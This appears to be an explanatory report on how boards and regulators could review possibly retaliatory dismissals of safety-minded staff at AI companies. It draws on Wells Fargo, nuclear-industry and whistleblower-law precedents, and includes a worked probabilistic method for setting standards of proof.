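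The review found evidence that some retaliation claims might have merit. Wells Fargo's chief executive, Tim Sloan, said the bank had handled the "majority" of cases appropriately and would investigate the others further, according to Fox Business' *Wells Fargo Admits to Issues With Its Ethics Line*. The bank later introduced outside legal review of certain retaliation claims and gave the ethics line its own team, according to Financial Planning's *Wells Fargo bends to critics in its latest response to scandals*.

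This approach can find people who never complained about their dismissal, perhaps because they could not afford a lawyer or did not know the law. But Wells Fargo searched only for callers who had given their names, about 40 per cent of the total. The anonymous callers may have included many of those who most feared retaliation, and managers may have guessed who some of them were. The 12-month limit would also miss retaliation by a manager who waited longer.

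An AI company could widen the search by covering resignations as well as dismissals and by using its concern register, which would include objections that never reached a hotline. An outside interviewer could contact former employees about six months after they leave, when they may have new jobs and feel freer to talk.

A board or regulator also has to act on the results. Wells Fargo's directors had received regular reports since 2005 showing that sales misconduct was the largest source of ethics-line cases and dismissals, according to the *Wells Fargo Sales Practices Lessons Learned Review* by the OCC, the federal agency that supervises national banks. The OCC had been getting the same reports since at least early 2010, but it found no record that its examiners had investigated the root cause. The board did not commission a thorough inquiry into the sales scandal until September 2016. Independent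 directors led that inquiry, and the law firm Shearman & Sterling conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents, according to Wells Fargo.

### Surveys and letters about a chilled workplace

A review of departures will miss employees who decided to keep quiet after seeing a colleague dismissed. Nuclear regulators call a workplace "chilled" when people are afraid to raise safety concerns. Surveys can detect this by asking employees whether they would report a problem, whether they have seen retaliation and whether they would use the reporting channel again. The board or regulator should break down the results by team where teams are large enough to preserve anonymity, because a company-wide average can hide fear within one team.

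After a finding of retaliation against one person, the NRC can also send the company a letter asking what it is doing to reassure everyone else. It can also write about a wider pattern without such a finding. In March 2016 it wrote to the Tennessee Valley Authority after concluding that operators at its Watts Bar plant did not feel free to raise concerns. With a letter like this, a regulator can address the effect on the remaining staff without first settling why the company dismissed anyone.

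The three researchers OpenAI dismissed said they feared that its communications about their departure had chilled a culture of open disagreement, the Associated Press reported. They could be right about this even if OpenAI is right about their misconduct. An anonymous survey by an outside firm could test their claim, especially if the company had asked the same questions earlier in the year.

### A procedure for an AI company

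The following procedure combines the nuclear, labour-department and Wells Fargo precedents, with some additions for small technical teams. No regulator has prescribed it for AI companies. A company could use it before a dismissal or after a complaint, and apply it to a sample of past departures each year.

1. **Identify recent dissenters.** The compliance officer checks the concern register for anyone who raised a safety concern in the past 12 months, and asks the employee about concerns that nobody logged. The company should send every proposed dismissal of technical staff through this check. If it sent only dissenters' cases, a manager could work out who had used the anonymous channel.
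2. **Freeze the records.** The company preserves messages, drafts, access logs and performance reviews before the reviewer tells the managers about the inquiry. Waiting until afterwards gives them time to delete things.
3. **Interview the deciders separately.** The reviewer asks each of them who first suggested dismissal, when, for what reason, and what they knew about the concern. They should answer before reading one another's statements. The employee then sees the allegation in enough detail to reply.
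4. **Test the stated reason.** The reviewer goes through OSHA's questions and checks the answers against documents made before the dispute.
5. **Choose comparators before seeing outcomes.** One person writes down what counts as a similar case. Another finds the matching files and hides the punishments and any mention of safety concerns. The reviewer settles the list and only then sees what happened to each employee. Otherwise it is too easy to find a reason for excluding an inconvenient case.
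6. **Report to independent directors.** The reviewer sends the findings to directors who are not executives and had no part in the decision, at the same time as management receives them. The directors answer each recommendation in writing.

In the evaluator's case, the reviewer would learn from separate interviews that her manager first proposed dismissal two weeks after her message, and that the head of research, who had also received the message, supported the proposal. The reviewer might then choose to compare her with the four evaluators under the same manager who had been late at least as often as she had. After uncovering the outcomes, the reviewer would find that all four had kept their jobs. An independent director would have good reason to stop the dismissal.

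The same steps could clear the manager. If the company had dismissed three of those four colleagues, none of whom had objected to a launch, her dismissal would look consistent with its normal practice. The reviewer would still need to ask why the manager dismissed her at that time.

Cases involving secrets are the hardest to review this way. A reviewer without clearance to see the leaked material cannot judge how serious the leak was, and one with clearance probably works for the company. Approving two or three outside reviewers and arranging their secure access in advance would help, because the company would not have to negotiate this during a dispute.

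### Who could run the review

| Reviewer | Present powers | Access | Conflicts and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Can order a review, stop a dismissal or discipline executives, if the board has given it that authority | Company records and staff | Directors may own shares or have approved the disputed launch, and they depend on managers for information |
| Outside law firm | Only those its client gives it | Whatever the client opens; former employees can refuse to talk | The company pays the firm and may hire it again |
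| Labour agency | Can investigate complaints under the laws it enforces, and sometimes order reinstatement | Documents and witnesses from both sides | Few staff, long delays and little federal coverage of AI safety |
| California attorney general | Can subpoena evidence and sue over violations of state law | Evidence relevant to a suspected violation, apart from privileged material | An elected official with many other priorities |
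| EU AI Office | Can demand information and evaluate models; the European Commission can fine providers | Material about compliance with the AI Act | Cannot decide an individual's dismissal claim |

Of these reviewers, only a board committee can routinely intervene before a dismissal. Its independence depends on its members' past decisions as well as their job titles. A director who voted for a launch that an employee opposed should not judge that employee's dismissal.

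When a board hires a law firm to review a dismissal but controls what the public learns, outsiders may be unable to check the findings. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he returned, the company had the law firm WilmerHale investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between Altman and the old board, not to concerns about product safety. OpenAI published a summary but not the full report, so outsiders could not check how the firm had distinguished loss of trust from safety concerns.

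In California, an employee can complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who enforces section 1102.5. The attorney general has broader investigative powers and supervises charitable assets, which matters at OpenAI because a charity controls the company. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation of a large developer's safety duties, but the law leaves retaliation lawsuits to employees. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of reports from covered employees, but it need not show how many of them later lost their jobs.

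The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has a less direct way to review dismissals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models. Under the code, staff surveys and a commitment not to retaliate are signs of a healthy risk culture. The AI Office could ask a company for its survey results and treat evidence of retaliation as a reason to doubt the company's risk management. An employee who wanted compensation would still have to go to a national court.

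The best arrangement available now would combine several of these reviewers. Independent directors would commission the review from a firm that had done no work for the company and could do none for a year afterwards. The firm would send its factual findings to the directors and a regulator at the same time. Because no American regulator can impose this on an AI company as the NRC did at Millstone, the company would have to agree to it in advance. Agreeing on a reviewer after a controversial dismissal would be much harder, because each side would suspect the other's choice.

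### Whether the inquiries into OpenAI cover the dismissals

Nothing public indicates that the California or federal inquiries of autumn 2026 cover the dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, two days before the press reported the dismissals. The subpoena was part of an investigation into incidents caused by the company's operations and models, including the break-in at Hugging Face, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

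Nolan noted that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, is reportedly investigating AI safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball describes the state and federal inquiries as concerned with cybersecurity. House Democrats did ask about the dismissals in their letter, but it cannot compel OpenAI to answer.

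The California investigators could still find relevant evidence by requesting OpenAI's communications with METR about the Hugging Face break-in. Those might include the conversations that Korbak says the company dismissed him for, and investigators could then see whether OpenAI had authorised them. The request would not necessarily cover personnel files or records of the search of the three employees' phones and of how OpenAI had treated other people who mishandled information. To examine those, the attorney general would probably have to widen the inquiry to possible retaliation. OpenAI's independent directors could ask for the same files without a subpoena.

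## How much proof each response should require

A director needs much less proof to ask for a dismissed employee's file than to punish the manager who dismissed her. In both cases the director will usually have several clues that prove little separately, such as a short time between her raising a concern and her dismissal, a vague dismissal letter, and colleagues who kept their jobs after doing what she was dismissed for.

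### Adding up weak clues

Probability theory offers a way to combine the clues. The prior odds are the odds of retaliation before considering any of them. If one in five dismissals like the evaluator's is retaliatory, the prior odds are one to four, or 0.25. Each clue has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears in retaliatory dismissals than in lawful ones. Multiplying the prior odds by every clue's likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

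The percentages below are illustrative guesses about the evaluator's case.

| Clue | Retaliatory dismissals that show it | Lawful dismissals that show it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of retaliation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 20% |
| Dismissal within seven weeks of a concern | 80% | 40% | 2 | 33% |
| Vague reason | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 43% |
| Comparators kept their jobs | 60% | 20% | 3 | 69% |

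The three ratios multiply to 9, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 2.25, or a chance of about 69 per cent. That meets the preponderance standard but not the clear and convincing one, because the chance that the dismissal was lawful is still nearly one in three. If "highly probable" meant 80 per cent, the evaluator would need another clue with a ratio of about 1.8. If it meant 90 per cent, the clue would need a ratio of 4, such as a message in which the manager complains about the employee's objection and asks how to get rid of her.

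Evidence that favours the company has a ratio below 1. Suppose that the manager had criticised her lateness in writing before her message, and that such notes exist in 60 per cent of lawful dismissals but only 30 per cent of retaliatory ones. The ratio is 0.5, and the chance of retaliation falls from 69 to 53 per cent.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent. Among lawful dismissals, for instance, those with a vague letter must be no more likely than the rest to involve unequal treatment. That may be false, because a careless manager can produce both. If the two clues were independent, 8 per cent of lawful dismissals would show both. If 12 per cent actually do, and 36 per cent of retaliatory dismissals still show both, the combined ratio is 3 instead of 4.5. The vague letter then adds no evidence beyond the unequal treatment, and the evaluator's figure drops to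 60 per cent.

The starting figure matters even more:

| Starting chance | All three clues independent | Vague letter adds nothing | Only unequal treatment counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 60% | 43% |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| 5% | 32% | 24% | 14% |

If the starting chance of retaliation is 10 per cent, three independent clues raise it only to 50 per cent, just short of a preponderance. A reviewer who cannot defend a particular starting figure can instead work out how high it must be for the evidence to reach a preponderance. It must exceed 10 per cent with all three clues, or 25 per cent with unequal treatment alone.

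A reviewer should not put "69 per cent" in a finding as if it were a measurement. The method is useful because the reviewer has to write down each assumption, so a colleague who disagrees can change one and see whether the conclusion still holds.

### What is known about the starting figure

The 20 per cent is a guess, because none of the available figures measure it. Measuring it would take a large set of dismissals of people who had raised concerns, in which the real reason for each was known.

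*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines how frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Its sample includes 27 cases in which an employee exposed the fraud. The employee stayed anonymous in 37 per cent of these cases. Of those whose names became known, 82 per cent lost their jobs, resigned under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

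This does not mean that 82 per cent of dismissed dissenters are victims of retaliation. The employees in the sample had exposed major frauds, which gave their companies an unusually strong motive to retaliate. They "alleged" this treatment, according to an earlier draft quoted by Fulcrum Inquiry (2007), so the figure seems to rest on their own accounts. Twenty-nine per cent of the named cases also involved a wrongful dismissal suit, and in these Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the company had fired the employee for speaking up or the employee had spoken up in revenge for being fired. The sample could also understate the risk of retaliation, since people who expected the worst treatment had the most reason to stay anonymous or silent.

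Surveys of ordinary employees give widely varying results. Jaeger reports that in 2023, 46 per cent of people who had reported misconduct told the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, that they had suffered retaliation. The organisation's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) put the figure for the United States at 44 per cent, double the 22 per cent recorded in 2013. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 16 per cent of employees but four in ten board members said they had faced retaliation or seen someone who reported misconduct suffer adverse consequences. Respondents decide for themselves what counts as retaliation, and many may be describing a cold manager or a lost project.

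Companies' own investigators find retaliation much less often. According to NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 4,052 organisations, they substantiated 16 per cent of the retaliation reports they resolved in 2025. This was the lowest rate among 24 types of report; the rate was 32 per cent for discrimination and 45 per cent for harassment. The difficulty of proving motive may explain part of the gap, but the employer is also judging itself, and a finding of retaliation exposes it to a lawsuit. NAVEX, which sells reporting systems, leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information, so the share of all retaliation reports that they confirmed is lower still.

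A starting figure of 20 per cent is therefore defensible, but so are 10 and 40. An AI company could improve the estimate by recording the outcome of every independent review, although collecting enough cases would take years.

### Why few employees win

Employees' win rates in official proceedings are lower than any of these figures. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley. OSHA found for the employee in 13 of 361 decided cases, or 3.6 per cent, and Labor Department judges did so in 6 of 93. By the end of June 2010, the department had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2010).

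Moberly found that two-thirds of OSHA's decisions for employers, and 95 per cent of the judges', relied at least partly on a missed deadline or the limits of the statute, so these decisions don't show that most of the employees were mistaken or lying. In one case, an employee agreed not to file a complaint while the two sides discussed a settlement, and the employer agreed not to object to the delay. The talks failed, the employee filed late, and the judge dismissed the complaint despite the agreement, so the dismissal isn't evidence of why the employer acted.

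When officials ruled on causation, employees won 10.7 per cent of the time at OSHA and 55.6 per cent before the judges. The judges' figure appears to come from only nine cases, and Moberly thinks OSHA was misapplying the burden of proof. Even so, the gap suggests that the result depends heavily on who examines the evidence and how.

Settlements also remove many good claims before anyone rules on them. Suppose that 100 employees complain and exactly half are right:

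1. Employers settle 30 of the 50 valid claims and 10 of the 50 invalid ones. That leaves 20 valid and 40 invalid claims.
2. Three-quarters of each group fail over deadlines or coverage, leaving 5 valid and 10 invalid.
3. Three of the five employees with valid claims can prove them, and nobody with an invalid claim wins.

Employees win 3 of the 60 decided cases, or 5 per cent, although half of the original claims were true. Under other assumptions, mostly false claims would produce the same win rate, so we can't tell from the rate alone how many claims were true.

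British figures have the same problem. Employees won 3 per cent of whistleblowing claims in 2020–21 and lost 10 per cent at a hearing, according to the barrister Joseph England's *‘Only 3% of whistleblowing claims are successful at hearing’* (2023). Roughly a quarter of the claims that reached a full hearing therefore succeeded. The conciliation service Acas settled a third of all claims, and employees withdrew another 28 per cent, many probably after a private settlement. He notes that the low success rate at trial could mean that motive is hard to prove and strong claims settle early, or that many people bring weak claims.

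More recently, none of 519 whistleblowing cases succeeded in one quarter of 2025–26, according to *More whistleblowing claims zero success*, advice to employers from the employment firm Halborns. This figure calls for caution because the breakdown by type of claim covers only individual claims on a newer case system, and officials are still reviewing the quality of the data, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Access to a lawyer also affects results. *Whistleblowing with Discrimination at Employment Tribunal*, a University of Greenwich report, found that whistleblowers who also claimed discrimination won less often and were more likely to represent themselves.

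### Matching the proof to the response

A board or regulator can choose a threshold for acting by comparing *F*, the harm of acting when the dismissal was legitimate, with *M*, the harm of not acting when it was retaliation. Acting is better when the probability that the dismissal was retaliation exceeds *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, which is the preponderance standard. If *M* is nine times *F*, the threshold is 10 per cent.

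The percentages in this table reflect judgements about those harms, and a board could reasonably choose others.

| Response | Harm if the dismissal was legitimate | Harm of not responding to retaliation | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve records | Minor legal and storage costs | The evidence may disappear for good | A complaint, or a recent entry in the concern register |
| Open an inquiry | Managers' time and some anxiety | Nobody learns what happened | About 10% |
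| Pause a dismissal for two weeks | Two weeks' pay and a delay for the team | The employee loses her income, and perhaps equity about to vest | About 25% |
| Reinstate or compensate her | The company pays or takes back someone it rightly dismissed | She bears the loss, and her colleagues learn to keep quiet | Preponderance |
| Penalise the manager | An innocent person loses pay, a job or a career | The manager may do it again | Clear and convincing |
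| Publish a finding that names the manager | Lasting damage to an innocent person's reputation | Other employees and employers stay unaware | Clear and convincing, after the manager has replied |

The company should preserve records before anyone estimates the probability of retaliation, because the estimate will depend on them. An inquiry can clear the manager, so opening one should not count as a finding against anyone.

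A short pause needs only slightly more evidence, provided the company can cut off the employee's access to its systems. Britain requires much stronger evidence for a longer pause. A dismissed whistleblower there can ask for interim relief, which can keep her pay going until the tribunal decides her claim. The statute requires the tribunal to think she is "likely" to win, as the Employment Tribunal's *Ms Deborah Abraham v Hound Technology Ltd* (2026) notes, and judges take "likely" to mean a "pretty good chance".

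*Whistleblowing and interim relief* (Wilson, 2026) describes the case of Brandon Duffy, a hotel worker. Duffy said his employer had dismissed him three days after he warned a manager about open fire-escape doors. The employer replied that it had decided to dismiss him for poor work three days before the alleged warning. The tribunal refused interim relief because the facts were in dispute. The Employment Appeal Tribunal sent the case back, saying the tribunal should have made a quick assessment of the evidence, including a voice recording.

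The high bar makes sense for a pause of that length. The Ministry of Justice counted 70,000 open individual employment claims at the end of June 2026, 51 per cent more than a year earlier, so an employer could spend a long time paying someone it had rightly dismissed. A mistaken two-week pause costs the company far less. But for either pause, a reviewer should follow the appeal tribunal's approach and weigh the available evidence, even when the two sides disagree about every important fact.

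The ordinary preponderance standard is justified for reinstatement and compensation because a wrong decision would do similar enough harm to either side. Jobs with access to model weights or dangerous test results are an exception. If there is a 60 per cent chance of retaliation and a 40 per cent chance that the employee leaked secrets, giving her the same access again could do great harm to people outside the company. The board could pay her in full and offer her work without that access. That work would be a poor substitute if her research career depends on using unreleased models, so the company should have to show what the security risk is.

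Punishing an individual manager needs stronger proof than compensating the employee, partly because the board can compensate the employee without punishing the manager. Once the employee is compensated, leaving a probable retaliator unpunished does less harm than leaving the employee unpaid would have. A fine on the company can rest on weaker evidence than a manager's dismissal, since a large company can absorb a mistaken fine. A preponderance of the evidence could likewise be enough for a regulator to publish a finding that a company probably retaliated, if the finding doesn't name the manager.

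At a 69 per cent chance of retaliation, the evaluator would get her job back or receive compensation, but the board would not yet have enough evidence to dismiss her manager for retaliation. If the starting chance was 10 per cent and the vague letter added nothing, the chance of retaliation would be 40 per cent. The board should then pause the dismissal and look for more evidence.

### Whether the employer should have to prove its reason

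Some facts will stay unclear even after a good inquiry, and laws such as SB 53 leave much of that risk with the employer.

The best argument for making the company prove its reason is that the company has the evidence. The evaluator knows the date of her dismissal and has the letter, which together bring the chance of retaliation to 43 per cent. The comparison that raises it to 69 per cent is in the company's files. If she must prove everything and the company produces nothing, she loses a case that she would have won with those files. The company would have to produce them or lose the case if it had to prove its reason.

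Supporters also point to the public cost of silence. *Impact Report 2025* (2026), from the British whistleblowing charity Protect, puts the cost to taxpayers of ignoring whistleblowers in three scandals at more than £400 million. One of the three was the Post Office scandal over its faulty Horizon computer system. However, people did speak up in these cases and nobody acted, so a different burden of proof might not have saved the money. Surveys are more directly relevant. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025) reports that half of employees who witness misconduct do not report it. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents employees, cites a finding that 59 per cent of those who would not report misconduct fear retaliation. Stronger protection could plausibly persuade some of them to speak, but few employees are likely to know who has the burden of proof.

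Critics reply that stronger protection also attracts strategic complaints from people who expect to be dismissed. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017) tested this in a laboratory experiment. When protection was easy to obtain and depended on what the reporter believed, participants made more reports, both truthful and fraudulent. The fraudulent reports gave investigators less reason to look into any report, which weakened deterrence. A stricter rule based on the facts reduced the problem.

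The experiment varied what qualified for protection, not who had to prove the reason for a dismissal, so it supports requiring specific, well-grounded reports more than it supports leaving the whole burden of proof on employees. Dyck and colleagues found no such problem with cash rewards for exposing fraud against the US government. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, where these rewards are widely available, and 14 per cent in industries without them. Yet the proportion of frivolous lawsuits was lower in healthcare. Dyck and colleagues used a crude measure, counting a suit as frivolous if the court dismissed it or it settled for less than $3 million.

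British employers' lawyers do report tactical claims. Halborns describes employees who present ordinary grievances as whistleblowing because they have not worked long enough to claim unfair dismissal. Whistleblowing claims rose from 2,928 in 2023/24 to 6,842 in 2024/25, according to Linklaters' *Employment tribunal claims*. But unfair dismissal claims nearly doubled and disability claims more than doubled over the same period, so most of the increase probably has causes not specific to whistleblowing. Employees should also have less reason to make tactical claims when the service requirement for unfair dismissal falls in 2027.

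A second worry is that a high standard of proof might force a company to keep an employee who is a security risk. Reliable figures on this are hard to find, but companies seem able to confirm most breaches of confidentiality internally. In NAVEX's data, investigators substantiated 73 per cent of reports about confidential and proprietary information. But a court is harder to satisfy than an internal investigator, and an AI company may be unable to show its best evidence without revealing the secret. Cutting off the employee's access and having a cleared reviewer examine the evidence would deal with much of this risk.

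Managers may also become afraid to dismiss anyone who has ever raised a concern. This is hard to measure because dismissals that never happen leave no record. The fear has some basis, since even a failed claim takes time and money. Joseph England points out that British employers rarely recover their legal costs when they win, which gives them a reason to settle weak claims. But employers' lawyers were similarly alarmed by a few early employee wins under Sarbanes-Oxley, and few employees won after that. A burden of proof that favours employees may therefore do little for them if deadlines are short and coverage is narrow.

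For reviews inside a company, the burden of proof should depend on whether the company kept proper records. An employee would first have to identify a specific safety concern she had raised, show that someone involved in the dismissal knew of it, and point to at least one sign of retaliation besides the timing. If the company had made a complete record of its decision before dismissing her, the reviewer would then decide on a preponderance of the evidence, favouring neither side. Without such a record, the company would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule would pose little risk to managers who documented a legitimate reason, and a company could not gain by keeping no record.
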